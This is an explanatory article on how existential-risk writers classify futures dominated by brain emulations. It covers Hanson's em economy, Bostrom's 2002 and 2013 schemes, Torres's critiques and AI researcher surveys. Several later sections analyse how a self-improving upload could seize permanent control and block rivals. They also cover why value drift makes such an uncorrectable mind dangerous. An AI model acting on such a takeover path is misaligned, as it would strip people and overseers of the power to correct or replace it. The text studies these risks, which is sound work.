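# How writers on existential risk and AI risk have classified futures dominated by brain emulations

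## What is a future dominated by brain emulations?

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the processing of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. A mind that runs this way is called an upload or, in the economist Robin Hanson's term, an "em". Since software is easy to copy, uploads could come to outnumber biological humans, do most of the world's work, or govern it. A future is dominated by emulations if they make up most of the population, produce most of the economic output, or hold most of the political power. Since the 1990s, some writers on existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) have counted such futures as catastrophes and some as successes, while others have said it depends on the particular future.

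### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running that very large model. Bostrom later described the process more concretely in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation. In his version, technicians freeze or vitrify the brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software traces the neural connections. Programmers combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a supercomputer runs the result.

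Brain emulation does not, in principle, require anyone to know how the brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do by understanding the programming language without understanding the program. The builders do need good models of the brain's small parts, and how small is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, a simpler stand-in can replace the finer workings without changing what the brain does. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, participants placed the level somewhere between models that track the firing of neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. They thought this would require scans at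 a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites as a sceptic, argues that the simulation would have to go down to molecules and that the project is infeasible.

Sandberg and Bostrom call something an emulation only if it has all the relevant properties of the original system, including the internal chain of causes. A simulation has only some of the original's properties. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative's way of talking would be a simulation at most.

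In 2008, the roadmap called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology". Carboncopies reports plans for a revised edition and points to many technical advances since then, but every account of a world run by emulations is still conjecture.

### What one can do with an upload

An upload starts out, psychologically, as an ordinary person. The arguments about what happens next depend on what people can do to software but not to each other.

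The most important feature of uploads is that they can be copied, and Hanson traced the most dramatic consequences to this. Copying an upload's state onto new hardware creates a second mind with the same memories, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. The copy doesn't need to grow up or be trained, so it can start work at once. The upload population can therefore grow as fast as factories can produce hardware, provided that someone pays for it and it isn't forbidden.

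An upload's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson calculated, on optimistic assumptions about nanomechanical computers, that a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that runs about 260 times faster than a biological one and draws about 16 watts. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth 2017) reports a later, higher estimate from Hanson, that uploads would typically run at a thousand times human speed and occasionally at a million times or more. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through a century in about five weeks. Uploads can also run slowly, which costs less.

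An upload can be paused by saving its state and switching off the hardware. The saved file also serves as a backup, so if the data centre burns down, the upload loses only what it has experienced since the last save. Hanson thought this could offer near immortality to those who could afford it. He also described a new kind of crime, in which a pirate steals one copy of an upload, makes millions of duplicates, and tortures them into working as slaves.

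Editing is harder to predict. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that giving an upload more computing resources or streamlining its architecture could make it smarter. Hanson imagined cruder methods, such as the software equivalent of drugs, which an experimenter could try repeatedly on a mind restarted each time from the same saved state. Any such change risks value drift, a change in what the upload wants. Experience can also cause value drift, and a whole population's values can drift when some copies multiply faster than others.

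None of this distinguishes uploads from other computer minds, and emulation is only one route to software with human-level abilities. Eth separates emulation from de novo AI, which people design or train without copying a particular brain, and from neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain but emulates no particular person. Systems that extend present machine-learning research would be de novo AI. The categories overlap slightly, since Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. Unlike the other kinds, an upload starts with a particular person's memories, loyalties and temperament.

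### Are uploads conscious, and are they good copies?

Everything so far concerns how emulations behave. Any judgement of a world full of them also depends heavily on whether they feel anything. Writers usually assume that emulations are conscious and faithfully preserve the character of the people they copy, and this also holds in the reference cases below.

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness might vanish abruptly when one tiny part is replaced, fade while the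 person sincerely reports that nothing is different, or remain. He finds the first two very hard to believe, but a biological theorist can reject this argument because it rests on plausibility. If the biological theorists are right, a world of a trillion uploads would contain no experience except in any remaining biological creatures.

It is also doubtful that early emulations would be faithful copies. Bostrom expects the technology to produce distorted, "human-ish" minds before it produces good copies, and expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI even before that.

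Whether an upload is the same person as the original is an old question, and Chalmers says he is unsure. The answer should matter a great deal to anyone about to have their brain sliced and scanned. It probably matters less for classifying whole futures, because conscious uploads with human memories would still be people, even if they were not the original ones.

### Where the idea came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave one of the best-known early descriptions of uploading in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the scene, as retold in *Pattern Identity*, a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull, places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain and scans the first few millimetres. Moravec's larger theme was that machines would be humanity's heirs. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expected another half century of growth in computing power to produce robots that learn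 like mammals.

Hanson's essay of the same year, to which Moravec contributed comments, asked a narrower question about what would happen if uploading arrived before anyone could write human-level AI. Human minds would then still be worth hiring, and copied ones would be the cheapest to hire. Hanson wrote of a sharp transition to an "upload-dominated world", and in 2016 he expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*.

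### Three reference cases

Authors who discuss a world run by uploads often have quite different worlds in mind. Three cases cover most of the range.

The single-upload takeover comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper. One upload makes itself smarter, uses the added intelligence to improve itself again, and pulls ahead so suddenly that everyone else is still at a roughly human level when it becomes powerful enough to stop them. It may then prevent anybody else from uploading. Biological humans are alive when this happens, and the upload decides how many stay alive, along with everything else. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists a world-dominating upload as one example of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes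 and territory. The term is neutral, since a democratic world republic could also be a singleton.

If a single upload took over the world, daily life would depend on what that upload wanted or tolerated. If it were indifferent to people, they might work and raise children much as they do now, but neither they nor their descendants could upload themselves. If it were cruel, which is Bostrom's worst case, the world would be worse than worthless.

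The subsistence emulation economy is a multipolar outcome, in which many agents compete and none can set the rules for all. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* puts the number of uploads in the trillions. Most are copies of a few exceptionally able and hard-working people, because an employer can fill a thousand vacancies with copies of the best candidate. Copying goes on until wages fall to the cost of running an upload. Biological humans are a small minority who live on investments, if they had any when wages fell; in 1994 Hanson foresaw "a rich but marginalized lineage" for people who choose not to be highly copied. Owners of capital hold what power there is, along with clans of copies of the same person, which Hanson considers natural units for finance, law and political representation.

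Emulations in this economy spend nearly all their time working. Their surroundings can be splendid, since a virtual penthouse costs almost nothing, but they may have little or no leisure to enjoy them. Slate Star Codex describes some ways employers could use copying. A hospital could save the state of an emulated surgeon after a full night's sleep. Whenever the working copy tired, the hospital would delete it and start again from the rested state. Or a firm could keep one emulation on permanent holiday and copy it a thousand times each morning. Each copy would work for a day, with memories of a life of leisure, before the firm deleted it. Hanson expects these emulations to be unusually relaxed about deletion, since those who mind it would not volunteer for such jobs. An emulation could even retire by running more slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, an emulation with $10 in savings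 could run a thousand times slower and pay the ten cents a year out of 1% interest.

In a shared emulation society, uploads are again the majority, but institutions protect the interests of both uploads and biological humans. Parts of this case appear in Hanson's 1994 political advice. He wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions, and he warned against treating them as property. If voters insisted on action, he preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose out. He also noted that "one man, one vote" would need rethinking once a voter could make more voters. Power rests with laws that neither group can override. Either one world government or several states could enforce those laws, so a shared emulation society may be a singleton or a multipolar outcome.

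Biological humans and uploads share daily life there. A biological woman might work with one upload, rent her home from another and be divorced from a third. The uploads can refuse deletion, and they have money left over from their earnings after paying for their hardware. That last condition goes beyond anything Hanson proposed. He did not think falling wealth per copy was bad for uploads who had chosen to copy themselves, and he conceded that his tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if wealth were measured per copy.

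### Survival, control and value

A person who calls one of these worlds a catastrophe might mean that humanity has not survived, that humans have lost control, or that the world is bad. In the subsistence emulation economy, for example, some of these claims could be true and others false.

Biological humans are still alive in that economy and some of them are very rich, so humanity has survived, but they are not in control. They are few and extremely slow compared with the uploads. A parliamentary debate that takes humans a week lasts about nineteen years for uploads running a thousand times faster. Humanity's survival and loss of control don't settle whether this world is good. Hanson thinks it mostly would be, since total wealth would be higher and the uploads would value their lives even when those lives are hard. A reader who thinks a decent life needs leisure and some assurance of waking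 up tomorrow will probably disagree.

Whether humanity survives and stays in control also depends on whether uploads count as human. If they do, humans run everything in the subsistence emulation economy, and humanity would be larger than ever even if the last biological human died while a trillion uploads carried on working. If they don't, humanity would be extinct after that death.

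## Do definitions of existential risk count emulated minds as humanity?

Bostrom's definitions, the best known, count emulated minds as humanity, so humanity survives as long as uploads do, even if no biological humans are left. He could still call such a world a catastrophe, but only if the uploads' lives were bad or the world had wasted most of its potential. Writers who define humanity as the species *Homo sapiens* would say that humanity had ended, however well the uploads lived.

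In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. People who follow this rule will try to prevent different outcomes depending on how they define existential disaster, and the rule doesn't help them choose among the outcomes they define as okay.

### Bostrom's definition of 2002

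The 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that comes from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Uploads are intelligent and come from Earth, so the first condition is not met as long as some of them are running.

"Potential" is harder to define. Bostrom mostly has in mind the chance to become a posthuman society, made up of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. An upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a brain and can restart from a backup would probably count as posthuman. Uploading is therefore one way for humanity to fulfil its potential, and doesn't in itself count as a loss under the definition.

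Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. An engineered virus that kills everyone would be a bang.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse, for example, after using up the coal and oil that it would need to rebuild.
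- In a shriek, the world reaches some form of posthumanity, but only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom lists the single-upload takeover here.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, or keeps only a minuscule part of them. Competition among uploads could lead there.

Whether a future is a crunch or a shriek can depend on who counts as posthuman. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that permanently holds humanity back. He classes the outcome as a shriek if the superintelligence is itself a form of posthumanity. The same reasoning applies to an upload that stops anyone else from uploading. The outcome is a shriek because the upload is a form of posthumanity, even though the people it rules are stuck, as they would be in a crunch.

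Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He suggests that one might think a desirable posthuman world includes as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone alive today would be dead unless life extension or cryonics had saved them. He leaves the question open. Someone who accepts this view could call a late emulation world a catastrophe without objecting to how its inhabitants live.

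### What changed in 2013

Bostrom revised his scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). There, a risk is existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or could permanently destroy a large part of that life's "potential for desirable future development". The new classes replace posthumanity with technological maturity, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. They are:

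- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

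The most important part of the 2013 paper for emulations is its explanation of "humanity", which Bostrom uses to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no grounds for thinking that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If our descendants evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, he thinks this need not be a catastrophe in any sense and could be very desirable, depending on what they became.

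Bostrom was writing there about a species that changes, whereas uploading everyone would leave no biology at all. His reason applies equally to both cases. If people's value doesn't depend on belonging to a biological species, they would keep it after being uploaded.

Bostrom also says that permanently foreclosing any such transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe. On this view, if a world government permanently banned uploading and every other radical enhancement, the result could be a catastrophe even if every biological human were protected from harm, though most people would probably call that future safe. A future with no biological humans could be a success. His claim is about transformation in general, so a ban on uploading that left other routes open might not count as a catastrophe.

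### How emulations enter the stakes

Software minds also account for nearly all of Bostrom's estimate of what humanity stands to lose. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, he estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length. For biological humans who spread through the reachable universe, he puts the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of life. If future minds run mainly on computers, the lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ subjective years of life for emulated human brains.

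The emulation estimate, 10⁵⁴, is 10²⁰ times the biological estimate, 10³⁴. Anyone who cites 10⁵⁴ as the size of the stakes is assuming that emulated lives count. A biological theorist, who thinks uploads feel nothing, should use 10³⁴, which is still enormous.

Suppose that the larger number is right, that value is proportional to years of life, and that an emulated year is worth as much as a biological one. A civilisation that filled the reachable universe with happy biological people but never ran an emulation would then achieve about one part in 10²⁰ of the value it could have, which looks like a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, and one can avoid it by denying that value keeps rising in proportion to the number of lives.

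The estimate also counts years of life regardless of their quality. A subsistence emulation economy would come closer to 10⁵⁴ than a society that gave each upload more hardware than it needed, since the spare hardware could have run more uploads. Later estimates also leave out quality of life. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, expect the universe to have room for at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. That figure matters for choosing between futures only if those people's lives are worth living.

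### Why the verdict depends on value

Human extinction and permanent stagnation are largely descriptive classes. An observer who knew all the facts could apply them without deciding what makes a life good, by checking whether any intelligent life from Earth was left and whether it had ever reached technological maturity. Calling either outcome a catastrophe does require a value judgement. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2002 about "bangs", his term for sudden extinctions, noting that the definition assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

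She could not apply flawed realisation or subsequent ruination in the same way, because she would have to know what a good civilisation is like to decide whether one is dismally flawed or has had its prospects ruined.

An emulation-dominated future contains intelligent life from Earth, so it can't be human extinction in Bostrom's sense. It would probably not be permanent stagnation either, because researchers who can copy themselves and think a thousand times faster should reach technological maturity quickly. An exception would be a future in which one upload ruled the world and halted all research to protect its position. Otherwise, the future would count as flawed realisation, subsequent ruination, or no catastrophe at all, depending on how good the world is compared with what it could have been.

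One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a world where machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness. Such a world might be very rich and capable, with nobody there to enjoy it. The classification is slightly odd because it implies that humanity survived in a world where nobody feels anything. This follows from Bostrom's use of intelligence as the test for survival. He still counts the outcome as an existential catastrophe, as most people would want, but he does so because the world lacks value.

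### Torres's two problems

The philosopher Émile Torres has criticized Bostrom's definitions of existential risk. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) argued that definitions based on the species wrongly count some futures as existential catastrophes, and that definitions based on potential leave out some futures that should count.

Torres calls the fault in species-based definitions the Problem of Good Extinction. Over millions of years, humans could evolve into a new species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. That species might learn to build technologies capable of destroying the universe, and also to make sure that nobody uses them that way. *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of our species would have to call this a catastrophe. The same would be true if everybody uploaded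 voluntarily and flourished.

Torres illustrates the Problem of Bad Extinction, which concerns Bostrom's 2002 definition, with a scenario in which researchers upload one person, who turns out to be a religious extremist. The upload copies itself into a large population, and the copies build a superintelligence and improve themselves until they are as far above humans as humans are above guinea pigs. They all keep the extremist's beliefs, which lead them to destroy humanity. They then colonise the cosmos, achieve unprecedented economic growth and live happily. Under the literal wording of the definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled its potential, at least as transhumanists (who want to use technology to transcend human limits) understand potential.

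Bostrom could partly reply that a universe full of zealots may well be a shriek, a world that realises only a narrow band of what is possible *and desirable*. But Torres stipulates that the zealots are happy. If their lives are good, the main remaining objection is to the massacre. Killing eight billion people might destroy 400 billion years of life, which is less than one part in 10⁴² of Bostrom's emulation estimate. To call the outcome an existential catastrophe, Bostrom would have to say that the uploads' beliefs spoil their lives, or that exterminating humanity matters for some reason besides its effect on total value. Torres points out that Bostrom does regard such outcomes as existential risks and has written at length about how to prevent them. So the counterexample suggests that Bostrom's definition doesn't capture everything he cares about.

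Torres also objects more broadly that no fact settles what "potential" means. A transhumanist might measure it by intelligence and growth, while an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity reaches it by returning to hunting and gathering. The anarcho-primitivist would regard a universe of uploads as about the worst failure imaginable.

Torres tentatively proposes defining an existential catastrophe by whether it affects the current population or any future population that we care about. If we'd be glad to become the wiser species, its arrival is no catastrophe, while the extremist's copies cause one because they kill people we care about. This gets both examples right. But it leaves the disputed question to the reader, since people who care about future uploads will classify the same emulation world differently from people who don't.

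### Senses of extinction

Even "extinction" turns out to have several meanings. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) is a history of the idea, and while the book was still forthcoming, Torres wrote in Salon (2023) that humanity could undergo at least six distinct types of extinction. The article defines three of them:

- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and never comes back.
- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
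- Normative extinction happens if we do have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that successors ought to have.

Replacing every biological human with uploads would be terminal extinction, but it would not be final extinction if uploads count as successors. Whether it was normative extinction would depend on what the uploads were like and what one requires of a successor. Someone who requires consciousness and thinks uploads have none would call it normative extinction. So might someone who requires leisure or love, if competition had eliminated these among the uploads. This comes close to Bostrom's category of flawed realisation, but Torres classifies the failure as a kind of extinction.

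In the later *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) warns that apparent agreement can hide these differences. Two people may both say that we must avoid human extinction, while one wants to preserve our species and the other would be happy to see a "superior" one replace it. Torres calls the second kind of person "pro-extinctionist". The label fits someone who wants new machines to supersede us, but it is harsher when applied to someone who wants everyone to upload, because if uploads are the same people as their originals, universal uploading could wipe out the species without ending anyone's life.

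How the replacement happens also matters to Torres, who separates Going Extinct (the process) from Being Extinct (the state that follows). Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only insofar as the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On that view, replacing humanity with emulations would be bad if it happened by massacre but not if it happened by voluntary uploading, even if the resulting worlds were identical. Under Bostrom's definitions, both worlds could easily fall in the same class, because the definitions concern what becomes of intelligent life in the long run.

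### Why a body might matter

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns rejects the broad definition more directly. She agrees with Bostrom that the mere existence of *Homo sapiens* isn't enough for humanity to survive. Suppose a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can barely survive and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. Or suppose a virus destroys everybody's ability to reason, or every human being leads a wretched life. The species still exists in each case, but she thinks humanity has ended, because what we value about it includes reason, culture and flourishing.

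One might infer that humanity is nothing more than those abilities and achievements. Uploads could then carry it on, and perhaps do better than we do, since they wouldn't get ill and might not feel physical pain. Finneron-Burns notes that if the achievements are all that matters, people who worry about existential risk should perhaps stop trying to delay human extinction and focus on ensuring that capable machines exist before it happens. She cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live significantly better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

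To solve this problem, she proposes adding the body to the definition, so that humanity consists of human bodies *with* reason, culture and flourishing. Under this definition, humanity would end if uploads replaced humans, even if the uploads could do everything humans can. She says this outcome would be no better than human extinction.

Finneron-Burns acknowledges that this needs an argument for why bodies matter, and she borrows one from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It can matter *to us* that our own kind writes the music and does the science, because we feel kinship with other humans, even though it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which beings do these things.

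Someone might reply that what her sister is made of makes no difference, as long as the sister remembers their childhood and still laughs at the same jokes. Kinship is a weaker reason for excluding uploads than for excluding AI built from scratch, because uploads would start out with human memories and human relatives. It becomes a stronger reason for excluding uploads after a few thousand generations of copying and editing, when they might have little in common with anyone alive today.

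### The wording in surveys of AI researchers

Most people who estimate the risk from AI answer a different question from Bostrom's. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment "of the human species". This wording refers to the species and treats a lasting loss of power as comparable to extinction.

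AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

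As Portfolio stresses, these estimates cover disempowerment as well as extinction. They also differ from estimates of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. A respondent might expect uploads to push biological humans aside permanently and count this as disempowerment, while Bostrom might class the same world as a success. Conversely, a permanent ban on human enhancement would leave the species alive and in charge, so it wouldn't count in the survey, though Bostrom thinks it may be an existential catastrophe.

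### The three reference cases under five definitions

The table shows whether each reference case would count as a catastrophe. It assumes that the single upload is selfish and that nobody can ever remove it, and that biological humans survive in all three worlds. For the AI Impacts question, it also assumes that uploading counts as an AI advance.

| Definition | Single-upload takeover | Subsistence emulation economy | Shared emulation society |
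|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, a shriek | A whimper if competition destroys what we value; otherwise no | No, unless it locks in a small future |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, a flawed realisation | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination if the world is bad enough; otherwise no | No, unless it locks in a small future |
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No |
| AI Impacts question | Yes | Yes, unless uploads belong to the human species | Probably not |
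| Torres's 2015 proposal | Depends on how the upload treats people | Depends on whom we care about | No |

Bostrom counts a takeover by a single upload as an existential catastrophe because one mind's wishes would replace everything else the future could have held. It isn't extinction, since biological humans survive. It also counts as a catastrophe for AI Impacts, whether or not the upload counts as human, because the rest of the species loses its power either way. Torres's proposal requires that people die or that their quality of life fall drastically and permanently. A cruel upload would meet that condition, but an indifferent one that let people work and raise children as they do now might not, unless we also care about the posthumans they could have become.

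Bostrom's two schemes differ mainly in the labels they give the subsistence emulation economy. The 2002 scheme uses "whimper" for a posthuman world that gradually loses what we value. The 2013 scheme calls the economy a flawed realisation if it is already dismal when it reaches technological maturity, and a subsequent ruination if it has good prospects at that point but competition later ruins them. Someone who agrees with Hanson that hard-working uploads have lives worth living might class it as neither. The AI Impacts answer depends on whether uploads belong to the human species, because if they do, humans have not lost power. Under Torres's proposal, someone who cares about the uploads will ask how their lives go, while someone who cares only about biological humans will ask what happened to those who owned nothing when wages fell.

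The shared emulation society does well under all five definitions, but under Bostrom's only if it does not permanently give up settling space. If its founders adopted an unrepealable law against settling beyond Earth, everyone might live pleasantly, but the society would give up almost all of the 10⁵⁴ years. The answer to AI Impacts' question is only "probably not" because biological humans, though protected by law, are a minority there. A respondent who thinks a species loses its power once others outnumber it could answer yes.

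Some of these verdicts change if the last biological human in each world dies peacefully, after several generations in which people chose to upload or to have no children. Bostrom's verdicts stay the same. The extinction row changes to "yes" in every column, and so does the AI Impacts row, except where a respondent counts uploads as members of the species. Under Torres's proposal, the answer for the shared emulation society is still "no", provided that we care about the uploads. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended in all three worlds, including the one where the uploads and the last biological humans had lived together peacefully.

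## Why was a takeover by one upload listed as an existential risk?

Bostrom included a takeover by one upload in his 2002 list of existential risks because one person's wishes could permanently determine what happens to the whole world. This could happen without anyone dying, and the upload could be healthy and happy.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom gave the entry the title "Take-over by a transcending upload". It fills two short paragraphs, and he hedges most of the steps. Bostrom reasons roughly as follows:

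1. Uploads arrive before human-level AI.
2. An upload is much easier to enhance than a biological brain.
3. Beyond a certain point, enhancement feeds on itself. The upload works out how to make itself smarter, the smarter version is better at this than its predecessor was, and so on.
4. If this happens suddenly, one upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at a roughly human level.
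5. Its intelligence gives it power. It might rapidly invent new technologies, for example, or perfect designs for nanotechnology.
6. If it wants to stop others from uploading, it may be able to.
7. The future then reflects the preferences of one selfish upload.

The first step, in which uploading arrives before human-level AI, leaves the upload with few competitors. If human-level AI already existed, other programs could improve themselves in the same ways, and the upload would have no obvious head start.

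The fourth step matters because Bostrom worries much more about a gap in ability than about machines that are only as capable as we are. In a footnote, he calls it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate us in a conventional war.

The sixth step helps make the result permanent. Human dictators grow old and die, and their successors are sometimes milder. An upload with backups might never die. By forbidding anyone else to upload, it would also block the most obvious way for a rival to catch up.

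### Why it is a catastrophe if the upload is a person

Suppose the upload is a mathematician who cares only about mathematics. She takes over the world, fills the reachable universe with computers that prove theorems, and leaves the people on Earth alone as long as they don't interfere. They fall in love and grow old much as they do now. But their descendants can never upload themselves or settle another planet, and only the mathematician has a say in what happens beyond Earth.

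This is a shriek even though the mathematician is posthuman and may be very happy. Bostrom would count her life as worth something, but the loss is what billions of other people and their descendants might have done with the same resources.

A takeover by one upload isn't extinction, because people survive. Even if the uploaded mathematician killed everyone else, this would not meet Bostrom's literal definition of extinction, since she is intelligent life from Earth. He doesn't apply this reasoning to AI that people design. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the bangs, although the superintelligence would outlive us. His definition depends only on intelligence, which weakens the possible defense that an upload is a person and a calculating machine the size of the solar system isn't.

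### Would a benevolent upload count?

Bostrom specifies an egoistical upload. A kind upload might take over only because it feared that somebody worse was about to. If it prevented wars, let others upload, and gave up its special position once good laws were in place, the world would lose little. Such a takeover would not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions, and it might lead to a shared emulation society.

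It's less clear how to classify a benevolent upload that keeps control permanently. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagines a fully reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. He thinks we would face an existential risk even if everyone agreed on the wish, because the future that looked best when we chose it could turn out to be dismally flawed. A benevolent upload with absolute power would be in much the same position, except that it wouldn't need anyone else to agree with its choice. For example, a well-meaning European who gained this kind of power in 1700 might have ended hunger but kept slavery forever.

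Even a kind upload might not stay kind as it improves itself. Each time it rewrites part of its mind, its values may drift, and once it is far more intelligent than everyone else, nobody is well placed to notice the change or do anything about it. A benevolent upload is therefore safer if it stays correctable, which requires it to give up some of the power that made the takeover possible.

### The entries beside it

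Bostrom lists the upload takeover first among the shrieks, ahead of flawed superintelligence and a repressive totalitarian regime. He orders each of his lists roughly by how probable he thinks the scenarios are, though he offers the first list more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He thinks the shrieks have substantial probability but gives no numerical estimates for them.

Bostrom's 2002 ranking compares scenarios only within a single list, so it doesn't show that he feared uploads more than badly designed AI. Badly programmed superintelligence also appears fourth among the bangs, which means its total probability is divided between two lists. Since 2002, AI designed without copying a brain has advanced much further than emulation has, so anyone who ranked the shrieks today would probably put flawed superintelligence first.

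In the same paper, Bostrom suspects that people overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because films and novels have made them familiar, and he suggests shifting some belief towards boring scenarios. A takeover by one upload would make a good story, so this general advice also counts against placing it first.

In all three named shrieks, a narrow set of values controls the world, but the values have different sources. In the flawed superintelligence scenario, programmers give the AI the wrong goals by mistake, so perhaps nobody wants the result. In an upload takeover, only one person gets what they want. Under the repressive regime, a group, perhaps one with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, decides to allow only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain.

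More careful programming could prevent a flawed superintelligence but not an upload takeover, because Bostrom assumes that the upload succeeds in preserving the original person's values and consciousness. To prevent the takeover, people would have to choose someone else to upload, or stop any upload from getting so far ahead.

The upload scenario and the regime scenario are harder to tell apart if a company owns the computer and can switch the upload off. The company's directors might then decide what the upload does with its abilities, and the future would reflect their values. Bostrom's entry on the regime covers a similar case, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals.

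### Would one upload pull ahead?

The argument depends most on self-improvement being sudden, and Bostrom doesn't argue that it would be. He says one could imagine a feedback loop, then considers what would happen if it were fast.

Running an upload faster is the simplest way to enhance it, and could matter a great deal. But a faster upload would still have the same mind, and a person who can't solve a problem in one year may not solve it in twenty. It would also have to wait for factories and laboratories that run at ordinary speed, and the first uploads might be slow if the hardware of the time could barely run them.

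Making the upload smarter is harder than making it faster. Builders who had copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know how to redesign it. The upload wouldn't either, because it would know no more about its own workings than the original person did.

Even if the upload found some improvements, they might not lead to a runaway process. Suppose an upload starts with an ability of 100 on some scale, and its first improvement adds 10 points. If each later improvement adds only 90% as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and its ability never exceeds 200. If each improvement adds 10% more than the last, its ability grows without limit. The fourth step depends on which of these is closer to the truth for human minds, and nobody knows which is.

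The upload must also stay ahead of its rivals. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger considered the equivalent race to build general AI. They roughly guessed that about 100 teams would succeed within two years of each other, or about one every seven days if evenly spaced. They doubted that seven days would be enough to gain a decisive lead, because a self-improving system has to test each new version of itself. They expected several systems to take off at once, with chaotic results.

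Their guess concerns AI in general, and far fewer teams might be capable of emulating a human brain. A week could also be a long time for an upload if its progress depends mainly on thinking. If progress depends more on hardware supply or the time needed to test each change, a thousandfold speedup would help much less and the rivals would have a better chance.

Turchin and Denkenberger also point out that the owners of a runaway AI would probably still have its source code, and could start a second copy to hunt down the first. An upload would have the same problem if the laboratory had kept its scan. The second copy would begin with the same talents and a good idea of how the first thinks, but it might agree with the first and join it.

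### Groups of copies instead of a lone genius

Copies of one upload that agree with each other could take control even if none of them were superhuman. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

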